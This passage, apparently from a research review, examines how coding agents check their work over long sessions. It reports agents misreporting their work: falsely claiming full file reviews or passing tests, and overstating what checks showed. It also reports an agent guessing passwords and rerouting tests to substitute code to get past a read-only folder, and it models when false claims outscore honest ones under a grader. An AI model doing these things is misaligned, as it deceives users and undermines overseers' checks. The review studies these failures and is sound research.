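| Previous stage passed or failed | 47.6 points |
| With or without compaction, stages with fewer than 40 tool calls | 6.2 points |
| With or without compaction, stages with 40 to 99 tool calls | 5.2 points |
| Requests so far total 1,500 to 2,999 words or at least 8,000 words (all earlier stages passed) | 6.4 points |

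The smaller gaps are consistent with a modest effect of length, but they could equally come from harder work, because longer requests tend to ask for more. The gaps linked to compaction could also reflect what the summary left out. The 47.6-point gap doesn't measure only inherited errors, for the reasons given above, but it is more than seven times as large as any of the others, so confounding would have to be severe to reverse their order.

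Agents don't appear to stop testing after a failed stage or to test noticeably more, which makes sense if they haven't noticed the failure. For the nine agents in Claude Code, the median number of tool calls was 4% to 18% higher after a failed stage than after a passed one, but the share of calls spent on testing barely differed, at 15.0% and 15.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. This comparison groups stages by whether the previous one passed, not by how late they came in the session, so it is weak evidence about the effect of session length.

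The steady pass rates can hide a decline. They count only runs that passed every earlier stage, so the mix of runs at the fourth stage differs from the mix at the first. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 runs involve easy features and 1,000 involve hard ones. In both groups, the agent's chance of passing falls by five percentage points at every stage, and a run leaves the comparison after its first failure.

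| | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy features: pass rate | 90% | 85% | 80% |
| Easy features: runs passing | 900 of 1,000 | 765 of 900 | 612 of 765 |
| Hard features: pass rate | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Hard features: runs passing | 500 of 1,000 | 225 of 500 | 90 of 225 |
| All surviving runs: pass rate | 70.0% | 70.7% | 70.9% |

The overall rate rises slightly even though the agent gets worse at both easy and hard features. Runs on hard features drop out first, so runs on easy features make up a growing share of those that remain.

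The same thing could happen with strong and weak agents. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 83.6% of first stages and DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 52.1%, so Opus must account for a larger share of the surviving runs at the second stage than at the first. But only the longer features have a fourth stage, and those may be harder, which would lower the rate. We can't tell from the pooled figures whether the two biases cancel out.

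One way to avoid this would be to give every run the reference code at the start of each stage, whether or not the agent passed the previous one. All runs would then continue to the end without carrying over errors from earlier stages.

These comparisons all measure whether the code was correct, but the users' complaint is about the checking. An agent could write fewer assertions at each stage and keep the same pass rate, particularly if its assertions caught few errors to begin with. This is quite possible in this benchmark, where a passing test was weak evidence that the code was correct.

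### Other benchmarks with many requests

Several other 2026 benchmarks use long series of requests, but the ones considered here don't show how checking changes from turn to turn.

*Soei* (2026) comes closest to everyday use, with 893 recorded episodes in which an agent edited code. In 27.4% of them, the agent handed back control without any check after its last edit. The agents mostly checked their work by running the changed program or trying its interface. Formal tests made up only 4.5% of all checks, so a measure based on test commands would miss most of this checking. The figures combine episodes from all points in a session, so they give a baseline for how often agents skip the final check but can't show whether that rate changes as the session goes on.

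In the sessions that Deng and colleagues simulated, the number of turns did not predict the outcome well. The simulated "software architects" and "new developers" both averaged about 26 turns per session, but the models ended up passing 78.5% of the tests for requested features with the architects and 35.6% with the new developers. The architects both gave clearer requirements and tested the work systematically, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of testing. Still, a long session can evidently go well when the user checks the work.

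*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the longest series of requests. Agents built a small web server and then changed it up to 100 times, with instructions to test their work. When they got no feedback from the hidden tests, a run ended at its first failure, and the best combination of model and harness passed an average of 6.2 turns.

A constant failure rate could produce the same average of 6.2 turns passed before the first failure, so the average doesn't show that the agent gets worse over the session. If an agent passes each turn with probability r, it passes r / (1 − r) turns on average before its first failure, ignoring the limit of 100. An average of 6.2 therefore requires r to be only about 0.86. The server also grows with each change, so later turns are harder to get right.

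Sobal and colleagues suggest that agents pay less attention to their instructions as the context grows. They often saw agents break a rule in the instructions about which fields may be empty, even though the agents could always reread the file containing it. They did not test the explanation about attention, and one of their examples doesn't fit it, because Kimi K2.5 broke the rule while writing the first version of the server, before anyone had asked for a change.

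## Standing instructions that are followed less as a session goes on

Sobal and colleagues suspect that agents pay less attention to their instructions as the context grows. Many users put rules such as "run the tests before finishing" in a configuration file, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the harness loads at the start of a session. By the shop's eighth request, this file would be about 90,000 tokens before the point where the agent decides whether to test. If Sobal and colleagues are right, agents could follow these testing rules less often as a session goes on.

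### A comment in every function

The most direct measurement of such a decline uses a rule unrelated to testing. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) told Claude Code to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit system. The rule is easy to understand and applies many times in one session, and a script can check exactly whether the agent followed it. Without the rule, agents wrote 1,669 functions and never added the comment.

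McMillan ran 1,650 sessions, which produced 16,050 functions in two TypeScript projects. Most used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the rest used Claude Opus 4.6 or 4.7. He varied four features of the configuration files:

| Feature | What McMillan varied | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule | Five places in a 250-line file | 67.7% at the top, 61.8% at the bottom |
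| Number of files | One, two, or two plus separate files for some folders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradiction | A second file forbids such comments, or doesn't | 64.1% with it, 63.7% without |

None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For position and number of files, the study can't rule out effects smaller than about six points. The result for length applies to the length of the file, not the session. A 250-line file is only two or three thousand tokens, so these sessions don't show how well agents follow a rule after several hours of work.

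The largest effect appeared within sessions. With each additional function, the odds that the agent included the comment fell by 5.6% on average (95% interval 4.9% to 6.3%):

odds at function n = odds at the first function × 0.944ⁿ⁻¹

If an agent complied 80% of the time at the first function, this formula would give 69% at the eleventh and 56% at the twenty-first. The real decline was less smooth and depended on the task. Two of the five tasks needed only one or two functions, so they can't show a trend. In the other three, compliance for components, the reusable parts of a web page, changed as follows:

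| Task | Functions 1–3 | Functions 4–15 | Functions 16–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build an analytics dashboard | 98% | 66% | 14% |
| Rework a sidebar | 66% | 35% | 24% |
| Add a login system | 90% | 55% | 84% |

Compliance showed no overall downward trend in the login task. Across all three tasks combined, compliance rose again late in the session, mostly because agents were then writing more page and layout files, where it stayed high throughout.

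### What the decline does and doesn't show

McMillan considers the number of functions an agent has written a better predictor of compliance than turns or elapsed time. Compliance was also related to total session length, but less strongly once he accounted for the number of functions. His view is plausible, because an agent can spend ten turns reading files without having to apply the rule. But the comparison is uneven, because he measured turns and time as session totals and functions by their order within each session. He didn't compare that order with the number of tokens before each function. Each new function lengthens the context, so context length could still be the cause.

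In 756 of the 1,150 main sessions, the agent at least once left out the comment it had been told to add. The median first omission was at the fourth function, and after that omission the agent still included the comment in 55.0% of functions. Agents never added the comment without being told to, so the instruction was still affecting their behavior, though they followed it inconsistently.

Compliance before the first omission is 100% by definition, so the 55.0% after it doesn't measure how far compliance fell. An agent with a constant 82% chance of including the comment would also have its median first omission at the fourth function. But its compliance afterward would stay at 82%, so one constant rate can't explain both figures. A mixture of careful and careless sessions could explain both, because careless sessions reach their first omission sooner and contribute more functions to the average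 that follows.

McMillan noticed the decline while examining the results and had not planned to look for it. A researcher who finds a pattern this way can choose among many measures, such as turns, cost, functions or file types, and will tend to pick the one that shows it most clearly. The overall trend is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 10⁻⁴⁹), and compliance also fell in the second project and with Opus 4.6. The cause is much less certain, because the functions also changed over a session, including their size and how many fit on one line. An agent might leave the comment out of a one-line helper at any point in the session. McMillan therefore considers the decline exploratory until someone replicates it independently.

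Each session also consisted of a single request. An agent has to apply the comment rule at every function, but "run the tests before finishing" applies only once per request. If the odds of following the testing rule fell by the same 5.6% with each request, an agent that followed it 80% of the time at request 1 would follow it 73% of the time at request 8, a drop a user would hardly notice. The decline would be larger if it depended on the amount of code written between requests. McMillan says his result may not carry over to more demanding instructions, such as running the test suite before reporting completion.

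### Rules that agents ignore from the start

A user who first notices a skipped test run at request 8 may assume that the agent used to follow the rule. In many projects, it may never have done so. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared configuration files from public projects with the code that agents committed while those files were in force. One language model extracted the instructions, and another wrote a script to check each one. The researchers could evaluate 2,053 instructions, including these groups:

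| Kind of instruction | Number | Mean compliance | Median compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% | 100% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% | 0% |
| All kinds | 2,053 | 59.8% | 100% |

The gap between testing and implementation details remained significant when the researchers excluded instructions with little evidence. The low figure for development process, which covers things like commit messages and branches, is less certain. Only 14 of its 50 instructions had at least three relevant commits, and when only those were counted, the category no longer differed significantly from the others.

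Voria and colleagues kept only rules that a script could check in the committed files, commit message or branch name. Running a test leaves no trace there, so the 270 testing instructions would not normally include "Run the tests before finishing". The 49.2% therefore reflects rules about things like which tests to write or which framework to use. In a sample of 94 scripts, only 67 correctly implemented their instruction. Some were too strict, and others counted a commit as compliant when it had nothing to do with the rule.

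The study didn't measure when in a session the agent made each commit, so it can't show a decline. For 54.4% of the instructions, agents complied in every relevant commit, and for 37.3% they complied in none. If agents usually stopped following instructions as a session went on, one might expect more instructions to be followed in some commits and not in others. This is weak evidence against a decline, because the median instruction had only three relevant commits, and those may all have come from short sessions.

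*Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes an instruction that agents ignored from the start, so compliance was no worse late in a session than at the beginning. The project's instruction files mentioned saving or retrieving notes 32 times, yet over five runs the agents almost never saved one voluntarily. In another run, four relevant notes were available, but the agent didn't look at any of them in 114 turns. These findings come from very few runs.

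A user can tell the two problems apart by checking how often the agent followed the rule in the first few requests of several sessions. If it rarely did so even then, starting a new session won't help.

### What developers objected to in 20,574 sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied real conversations between developers and agents from 1,639 projects. A language model found episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In 38.33% of the 16,118 episodes, the agent had violated an explicit constraint. In 22.58%, it had misreported the state of its own work, for example by falsely claiming that a test had succeeded. More than a quarter of these false reports also involved a violated constraint.

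The study has no separate category for skipped checks. If a developer complained that the agent hadn't run the tests, the episode could count as a violated constraint, a false report or both, but a skipped check that the developer didn't notice wouldn't count. Similarly, a rule in a configuration file affects this data only if someone mentions it in the conversation.

Tang and colleagues don't break down the episodes by session length or by when in a session they occurred. The nearest comparison is between agents in code editors and agents on the command line. Command-line sessions were longer, with a median of five user messages against three, but had fewer episodes per message (0.051 against 0.132). This is the opposite of what one would expect if length were the main problem, though the two groups also used different agents for different kinds of work. With medians this low, most sessions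 ended well before an eighth request.

The researchers attributed only 4.30% of episodes to context loss, defined as the agent contradicting something established earlier in the conversation. They attributed 36.49% to the agent failing to follow a clear instruction for no identifiable reason. Episodes in which a rule had gradually lost its effect could easily be counted in the second group, so the low figure for context loss doesn't rule out such a decline. The model's labels for causes also matched the human experts' labels only 72% of the time, making them less reliable than all its other labels except those for damage.

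When a session had at least one episode, the next session in the same project also had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. Some projects and users probably have more trouble than others, regardless of session length.

*ContextEcho* (2026) copies long Claude Code and Codex sessions at several points, including before and after compaction, and tests how the model behaves from each one. It finds that even frontier models can drift from their usual assistant manner as a session continues. This is a change in style, and an agent can become more casual without testing its work less. The same method could be used to study whether agents keep following rules about testing.

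### Repeating the rule when it applies

Repeating a rule at the right moment might help an agent that still has the rule in its context but applies it inconsistently. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness called OpenDev that does this with short messages called system reminders. In one of its examples, an agent is instructed to always run the tests after editing code, but later in a long session it stops doing so, even though the instruction is still in the prompt. OpenDev inserts a reminder just before the agent would otherwise go wrong. Repeating all the instructions every few turns would take up context with rules that don't apply at that moment.

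McMillan also recommends repeating rules during a session but didn't test this. Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026) came closer to a test in *OPRD*. They ran Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, twice on each of 200 repair tasks, once normally and once with reminders. In the second run, the harness used each tool result to determine whether to add a reminder for the agent's next step only. With reminders, the agent made fewer errors of all four kinds the researchers counted, including errors in checking its work after an edit.

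This is encouraging, but the reminders responded to what had just happened in the run, and a fixed sentence such as "run the tests" might help less. Luo and colleagues also trained the model to behave as if it had received reminders, and its errors fell from 446 to 222 without them. That training included thousands of successful coding runs, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the reminders alone.

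*One Run Is Not Enough* (Renor, 2026) found no measurable benefit from a different kind of reminder. After each compaction, the harness put the latest finding from a code-exploring subagent back into the prompt. Gemma 4 31B solved 47 of 98 tasks with this reminder and 48 without it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 8.3 percentage points worse with the reminder to 6.3 better. These reminders contained facts about the code rather than rules, and the harness had something to insert at only about half to two-thirds of compactions.

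Renor's results also show how easily a small trial can mislead. In the first 48 tasks, the agent solved 29 with the reminder and 25 without it. In the next 50, it solved 18 with it and 23 without. When Renor ran 48 tasks twice without the reminder, the result changed for nine of them. Luo and colleagues also ran each task only once per condition, though they covered more tasks and counted errors instead of solved tasks.

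Reminders also take up context. Renor's notes, together with the tool and instructions for managing them, added about 2,000 tokens to every request. On one computing platform, the number of compactions in 16 runs rose from 23 to 45. A one-line testing rule would add far fewer tokens, but a user who adds another rule after every skipped check could eventually have the same problem.

A reminder to "run the tests" mainly affects how much an agent checks, even when the agent follows it. In the shop example, an agent could obey it by running the discount test that contains only a print statement. A harness that ran the test automatically would get the same meaningless pass. A more useful reminder would come before the agent writes the test and repeat the requirement: "10% off orders of €100 or more; test an order of exactly €100."

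## Claims of success made before the work is finished

An agent can follow a testing rule, run a good test and still give the user a wrong account of the result. Users who complain about early claims of success may mean any of three problems:

- Stopping early: the agent ends its run while part of the task remains undone. In an experiment by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, Kimi K2.7 Code stopped working on a database task when its work had earned 0.92 out of a possible 1.
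- Reporting more than was done: the agent claims an action it never took. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe an agent that listed a chart button among seven places where it had added a tooltip. It had imported the tooltip's code there but never attached it to the button.
- Reporting more than the checks showed: the agent ran a check, but the check doesn't support the claim. Another agent in the same study tested a rebuilt plugin with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the next real start.

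In the online shop, an agent might apply the 10% discount in the cart but not on the invoices, and tell the user so. It has stopped early but reported honestly. If it says it changed the invoices too, it reports more work than it did. If it changes both, tries a single order of €120 and says the discount works for all orders, it claims more than its check showed. Counting test runs is not enough to distinguish these cases.

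### Agents that stop with time left

Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench consists of 46 long tasks, such as repairing a data pipeline or reproducing an experiment, with a time limit of 90 minutes. Li and colleagues ran 17 models on every task. They divided each task into K subtasks, scored each from 0 to 1, and combined the scores into a reward:

R = (w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K)

Here r is the score for a subtask and w is its weight, and the weights are equal by default. If an agent completes three of five subtasks, half of the fourth and none of the fifth, its reward is 3.5 / 5 = 0.7. This is a dense reward, meaning it gives credit for partial progress, whereas a pass/fail score would treat this agent the same as one that had achieved nothing. The grader calculates the reward after the run, from the files and outputs the agent leaves behind.

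A task counts as solved at 0.95. Only 50 of the 782 runs got that far. The researchers' breakdown covers 660 of the 732 others:

| How the unsolved run ended | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Time ran out | 518 | 79% |
| The agent stopped by itself | 124 | 19% |
| Harness error | 18 | 3% |

Of the 124 runs that the agent ended, 14 had a reward of at least 0.75. The researchers call these false finishes because the agent had done most of the work and stopped with time left while hidden checks were still failing. They conclude that agents systematically overestimate how much they have completed. Fourteen runs are weak evidence for that, especially since seven come from one task, on which seven different models stopped at rewards between 0.80 and 0.87. That task may just have a requirement that is easy to miss.

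The benchmark also makes it hard for an agent to tell whether it has finished. The public checks test file formats and a few simple examples, while the hidden ones use harder inputs, such as renamed fields, missing values and compressed files. Once the public checks pass, the agent has to look for the remaining defects without a failing test to guide it.

The other 110 early stops had lower rewards. Kimi K2.6 stopped at an average reward of 0.11, with most of the work still to do. The grader ignores the closing message, so these stops may include some where the agent admitted that it couldn't finish.

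Timeouts dominate partly because of how the researchers built the benchmark. They adjusted the difficulty by running DeepSeek V4 Pro with a 90-minute limit, and the average run in the final experiment took 88.9 minutes. The runs that timed out were far from complete, with average rewards between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model. Most agents therefore ran out of time before they might have declared success. With more time, some of them might have declared it too early, so 19% is not a general rate of early stopping.

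Li and colleagues show that agents sometimes stop too soon, but they don't relate these early stops to context length. The average run used 9.8 million tokens, but that total counts the whole prompt again at each of about 239 steps, so the average is roughly 41,000 tokens per step. Comparing short runs with long ones wouldn't show whether agents stop early more often as the context grows, because stopping early itself makes a run short.

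### Claims to have read files that the agent never opened

A researcher needs a record of what an agent did to tell whether it has overstated its work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses file reviews because a trajectory shows which files an agent has read. In each of its five scenarios, the agent had to review a collection of files and write a one-page brief. One scenario was a security audit of a billing service with 100 files, and another was a check of 240 mathematical proofs.

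They tested eight commercial models in the companies' own harnesses and four open models in Claude Code, with 20 runs per model and scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three scenarios, which left 1,140 runs. A file counted as touched if the agent's tool results included at least one line unique to that file. This standard is lenient because reading one such line is enough. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each agent's final report with the list of untouched files.

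| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | |
| Incomplete, and the agent disclosed it | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Incomplete, and the agent didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Incomplete, but the agent claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

The last two groups, which the researchers call misleading, together make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. The prompts asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review, so brevity alone doesn't explain why a report leaves out a gap.

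The models' reports on incomplete reviews were misleading in different ways. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a full review in only 10% of its incomplete runs, but it simply omitted the gap in 66%. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a full review in 59% of its incomplete runs but never simply omitted the gap.

These rates come from demanding reviews and probably overstate how often agents mislead users in everyday work. The researchers made the collections large and spread the evidence across files, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behavior. They also developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

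Each collection contained one to four planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, so honest reporting did not indicate a better review, but these agents did warn the user that defects could remain.

### Better coverage with fewer admissions

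One obvious remedy is to make the agent read more. Smyth and colleagues tried this with six of the models by either requiring or forbidding the use of subagents, for 600 runs each. With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of planted defects that agents reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. Here is what happened to the final reports, with counts calculated from the published percentages:

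| Outcome | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 258 | 405 |
| Incomplete, and the agent disclosed it | 66 | 12 |
| Incomplete, and the agent didn't mention it | 69 | 85 |
| Incomplete, but the agent claimed a full review | 207 | 98 |

With subagents, far fewer reviews were incomplete. Misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs, and false claims of a full review fell by more than half, so a user would be better off with the subagents. However, the researchers emphasize that the misleading share of incomplete reviews rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, which means that agents with a gap in their coverage almost never admitted it.

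A main agent that receives only summaries may not know which files its subagents skipped. That would explain the missing admissions, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation. The paper cites Anthropic's acknowledgment that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

Every collection fits into the context window of every commercial model in the study. The largest takes up 76% of the smallest window and the others at most 27%, so these agents didn't skip files for lack of room. This doesn't rule out context rot. The study's closest evidence on the effect of length is that agents claimed a full review about as often after reading less than a tenth of the text as after reading nearly all of it. If a fuller context caused false claims, the second group might make more of them, but those agents also had less unread text to make false claims about. Each run was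 also a single request, so the results can't show whether false claims become more common over a session.

### A possible cause in training

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents for appearing to finish. In reinforcement learning, a grader often gives a single score for a whole run. If the grader can't tell finished work from a convincing report of finished work, it rewards both.

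A simple calculation, which is not from the paper, shows when a false claim would pay. Suppose a grader gives 1 for finished work, a for an honest report of partial work, and 0 for a false claim that it detects. If it detects false claims with probability d, a false claim earns 1 − d on average. It beats honesty whenever

1 − d > a

Suppose a grader gives finished work a score of 1, an honest report of partial work 0.4, and a false claim of success 1 if the claim goes undetected and 0 if it is caught. If the grader catches half of false claims, a false claim scores 0.5 on average, which is more than the honest report. A grader that reads only the closing message will detect few false claims, so it would have to score honest reports of partial work almost as highly as finished work to keep false claims from scoring better.

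The researchers also describe a second way this can happen, in which no grader rewards a false claim. If the training tasks are easy enough that models always do the work they report, then doing the work and claiming to have done it always occur together in training. The difference would appear only later, on harder tasks.

Both routes are hypotheses that the paper doesn't test, though some evidence is consistent with them. OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading. This suggests the extra training was not enough, but we can't tell how much it helped without results for a similar model that didn't receive it.

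Fu gives a similar opinion in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, a post based on experience with training such agents. Fu describes agents that reason about which tests a grader will probably run, write a few easy tests of their own and finish as soon as those pass. Fu distinguishes this from cheating because the agent only tries to satisfy the grader it imagines and doesn't tamper with the tests or the scoring. The post doesn't measure how often this happens. Fu also writes that the problem tends to get worse in larger and more capable models. Smyth and colleagues found no such trend in misleading reports among incomplete reviews, but Fu is mainly describing early stops.

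If training is the cause, the tendency to claim success too early is present from the first request, and starting a new session won't remove it. False claims could still become more common later in a session, because finishing the work takes more effort as requests get harder, while claiming to have finished stays easy.

### Real work that proves less than the agent claims

False reports in everyday programming rarely involve a countable list of unread files. Yang and colleagues started from the episodes of inaccurate self-reporting that Tang and colleagues had found in real sessions. They kept those in which the user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They could classify 339 such claims, some under more than one heading:

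| Problem with the claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% |
| Wrong account of a number, an action or a check's result | 45 | 13.3% |
| Faulty technical explanation | 42 | 12.4% |
| Evidence credited to the wrong source, object or version | 28 | 8.3% |

In 110 of the 235 claims that overstated success, an agent said something was complete when a required part was missing. One agent replaced a text field in a form with a dropdown, ran a successful build and reported that all changes were in place, but the controls for adding and editing entries on the same page still used text fields.

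Another 71 promised behavior under a condition that the code didn't handle. In one case, an agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. But the search page always requested 100 results, so the new default had no effect.

In the remaining type, with 56 claims, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof that the function works. Two claims belong to two types. The plugin tested with a mock client is one example of this type. In another, an agent added calls to a routine meant to create missing database tables and told the user that the tables would now exist. The routine discarded every block of database commands because each began with a comment, and the user got the same errors after a restart.

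In these examples, the agents had made the edits and the checks had passed. In the terms used earlier, the checks had poor coverage or strength, and the agents made poor use of the results by claiming more than they supported. Yang and colleagues suggest that a report should give the conditions of each check and what remains unverified. For the plugin, the agent would have reported that the test passed with the mock client and that it hadn't tested startup in the real program.

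Twelve claims (3.5%) credited real work or a real result to the wrong version. One agent reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy" when the health check was for an older version of the code. Mix-ups with older results therefore don't appear to account for most false claims.

These shares depend on what users notice and what agents admit. A feature that still fails is easier to notice than a wrong count. To find out how common false claims are, the researchers also took a random sample of 435 reports, at most one per session. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.2%), and three or more in 57. The true figure could be higher, because they didn't count claims they couldn't settle from the records. All the sessions come from public projects whose developers chose to share their logs, so the results may differ for company projects.

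The study doesn't compare reports from early and late in a session, or from short and long sessions. Such a comparison would need care because false claims make sessions longer. After a user challenged a claim, dealing with it took an average of 4.3 more user turns. Longer sessions could therefore contain more false claims even if agents made them at a constant rate.

The records usually contain enough information to show that a claim is false. The researchers used GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that compares each claim in a report with the trajectory before it. The detector flagged 87% of the claims they had labeled unfaithful, and 91% of the claims it flagged had that label. The same model found only 60% when simply asked whether the report contained any unfaithful claims. The researchers acknowledge that their labels and the detector may share some errors.

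### Evidence that agents collect but don't act on

An agent that claims more than it has done has often seen output that contradicts the claim. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents act on such output by giving them 102 repair tasks and breaking the environment in one of 12 ways. In one case, the source folder was read-only and belonged to an administrator. The agent's edit and its attempt to change the permissions both failed, which was enough to show that it needed outside help.

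For each run, a script marked the step at which the tool results had made this clear. With the six faults that an agent can't fix by itself, eight models collected enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, after 7.5 steps on average. What they did next varied:

- In 33.5% of runs, the agent continued to the limit of 80 steps.
- In 51.1%, it ended the run and marked its work as unverified, which was the correct response.
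- In the remaining 15%, it ended the run without marking its work as unverified.

The last group comes closest to premature claims of success, but some of those claims may have been true. For example, when a software package was missing, some agents tested their repair with a substitute. Across most of the benchmark, agents claimed 5,674 times that they had verified their work. The researchers confirmed 37 of these claims, refuted 17 and left 5,620 unresolved, so the share of false claims could be from 0.3% to 99.35%. The study provides good evidence that agents continue for too long, but almost none about how often they falsely claim success.

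An agent that continues for too long, like one that stops early, fails to use the result of a check. This behavior resembles the long runs after a correct patch that Cim and colleagues recorded. Sometimes it also undermined the checks themselves. With the read-only folder, Gemini 3.5 Flash eventually tried to guess passwords, then changed the test configuration so that the tests would run on substitute code.

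Chen and colleagues then gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a human, with instructions on when to use it. Agents took just as many steps to collect the evidence, but among pairs of runs where both had collected it, the share of runs that hit a limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. A small drawback was that 10 of the 816 runs with a temporary fault, which cleared after two failed calls, ended in a handoff with no repair. The tool also helped some models much more than others, and Qwen3-Coder-30B used it in only 19.7% of the runs where it should have.

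For that model, the researchers added a reminder that collected the relevant errors from the session and included an instruction to review what work was still possible. On a separate set of tasks, the share of blocked runs with a proper handoff rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. After a script repaired the environment, the agent solved 21.8% of the blocked tasks, up from 7.6%. These results support reminders more strongly than the small trials described earlier, but only reminders that contain the evidence from the session.

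Even agents that asked for help often gave an incomplete account of their work. According to another model's ratings, 99.7% of the requests fully described the obstacle, but 35.7% didn't fully describe what the agent had changed, what remained to be done or what it had verified.

The study counts steps after the evidence appeared, not tokens in the context, and every run began with a fresh task. The evidence usually appeared within about the first ten steps, so many agents failed to act on it while their context was still short. The study did not test whether agents would fail more often after several hours of other requests.

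## Shortening the history: compaction, masking and restarts

Removing old text before a recheck helped one model in the experiment on reasoning traces. In a coding session, though, the old text may include information the agent needs to write a good test.

Suppose the shop's agent is at step 20 of a session, where a step is one tool call and its result. It asks how vouchers affect the 10% discount, and the user replies: "Subtract the voucher first. A €105 order with a €10 voucher gets no discount." At step 21 the agent opens `vouchers.py` and sees that the shop stores vouchers as negative amounts. At step 200 it has to test this order, for which the customer should pay €95. If the agent no longer has the user's reply, it might take 10% off €105 and then subtract the voucher, which gives €84.50. It might then write a test that expects €84.50, which would pass if the code made the same mistake.

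### What happens to the voucher decision

In compaction, the harness waits until the history reaches a set length, then has a model summarize the older part. It builds a new prompt from the standing instructions, the summary and the most recent steps, and the agent continues from there. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, set their harness to summarize 21 steps at a time and leave the latest 10 in full. The first summary then comes after step 31, and another follows every 21 steps. By step 200 the harness has written nine, each based on the one before. If each summary keeps the voucher decision with probability p, independently of the others, then

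chance that the decision is still there = p⁹

With p = 0.95, that is about 63%. Real summaries aren't independent, since a detail that one summary states clearly will probably appear in the next. Commercial harnesses also compact less often. *CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Code with a 200,000-token window through sessions of more than 100 user requests, and it compacted once per session, at about 168,000 tokens. Codex also keeps the most recent user messages word for word, which would protect the decision only if the user had made it in one of those messages.

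Masking removes old tool output and leaves the agent's reasoning and commands in place. Tool output made up about 84% of the tokens in an average step in Lindenbauer and colleagues' preliminary runs, so this saves a lot of space. At step t, with a window of M steps, the harness replaces the output of step i with a short placeholder if

i < t − M

With M = 10, the contents of `vouchers.py` disappear at step 32. The user's reply stays because it isn't tool output. The agent can also see that it opened the file, so it knows where to look again, whereas a summary that omits the decision gives the agent no sign that anything is missing. However, the reasoning and commands still accumulate, so masking slows the context's growth but doesn't stop it.

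Dependency-based selection keeps the old tool results that the current step seems to rely on. In Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ContextWeaver*, the harness scores each earlier step by what it has in common with the current one:

score = 3 × shared files + √(shared identifiers) + 0.5 × recency

Identifiers are names in the code, such as function names, and recency runs from 0 for the oldest candidate to 1 for the newest. An earlier step qualifies only if it shares a file or at least three identifiers with the current step. If step 200 shares `vouchers.py` and four identifiers with step 21, step 21 scores about 5. A recent step that shares nine identifiers but no file scores at most 3.5. The harness links the current step to the highest-scoring steps and follows their links further back. It keeps the results of the current step, the two before it and three older steps in full, and reduces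 the others to summaries of at most 300 characters.

This works well if the agent is already thinking about vouchers at step 200. If it is looking only at `discounts.py` and mentions nothing from the voucher code, step 21 may not be selected. So the selection is least likely to bring back the file when the agent has overlooked the voucher case.

In a restart, the harness ends the session and begins a new one with an empty context and a written handover. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* describes a version from Anthropic in which a first agent sets up a feature list, a progress file and a Git repository. Later sessions read these and continue the work. The new agent doesn't have the old conversation, so the voucher decision carries over only if the handover includes it.

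| Method | The user's decision (step 20) | The contents of `vouchers.py` (step 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction | Stays if every summary includes it | Usually shrinks to a phrase or disappears |
| Masking | Stays | Disappears at step 32, but the command that opened the file remains |
| Dependency-based selection | Stays | Stays in full if step 200 has enough in common with step 21 |
| Restart | Stays if the handover includes it | Disappears unless the agent opens the file again |

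The entries for masking and dependency-based selection follow from each method's rules. The experiments on these methods used a single request per run, so no user added a decision halfway through.

A harness can combine these methods, and *Context engineering* (He, 2026) compares several of them for that purpose. ZenML's *Asynchronous Agents and Long-Horizon Task Execution at Scale* describes how a harness can also store the full history outside the context, in an append-only log from which the model retrieves older parts. Nothing is then permanently lost, but at step 200 the agent would still have to suspect that there was a decision to look up.

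### Masking against summaries

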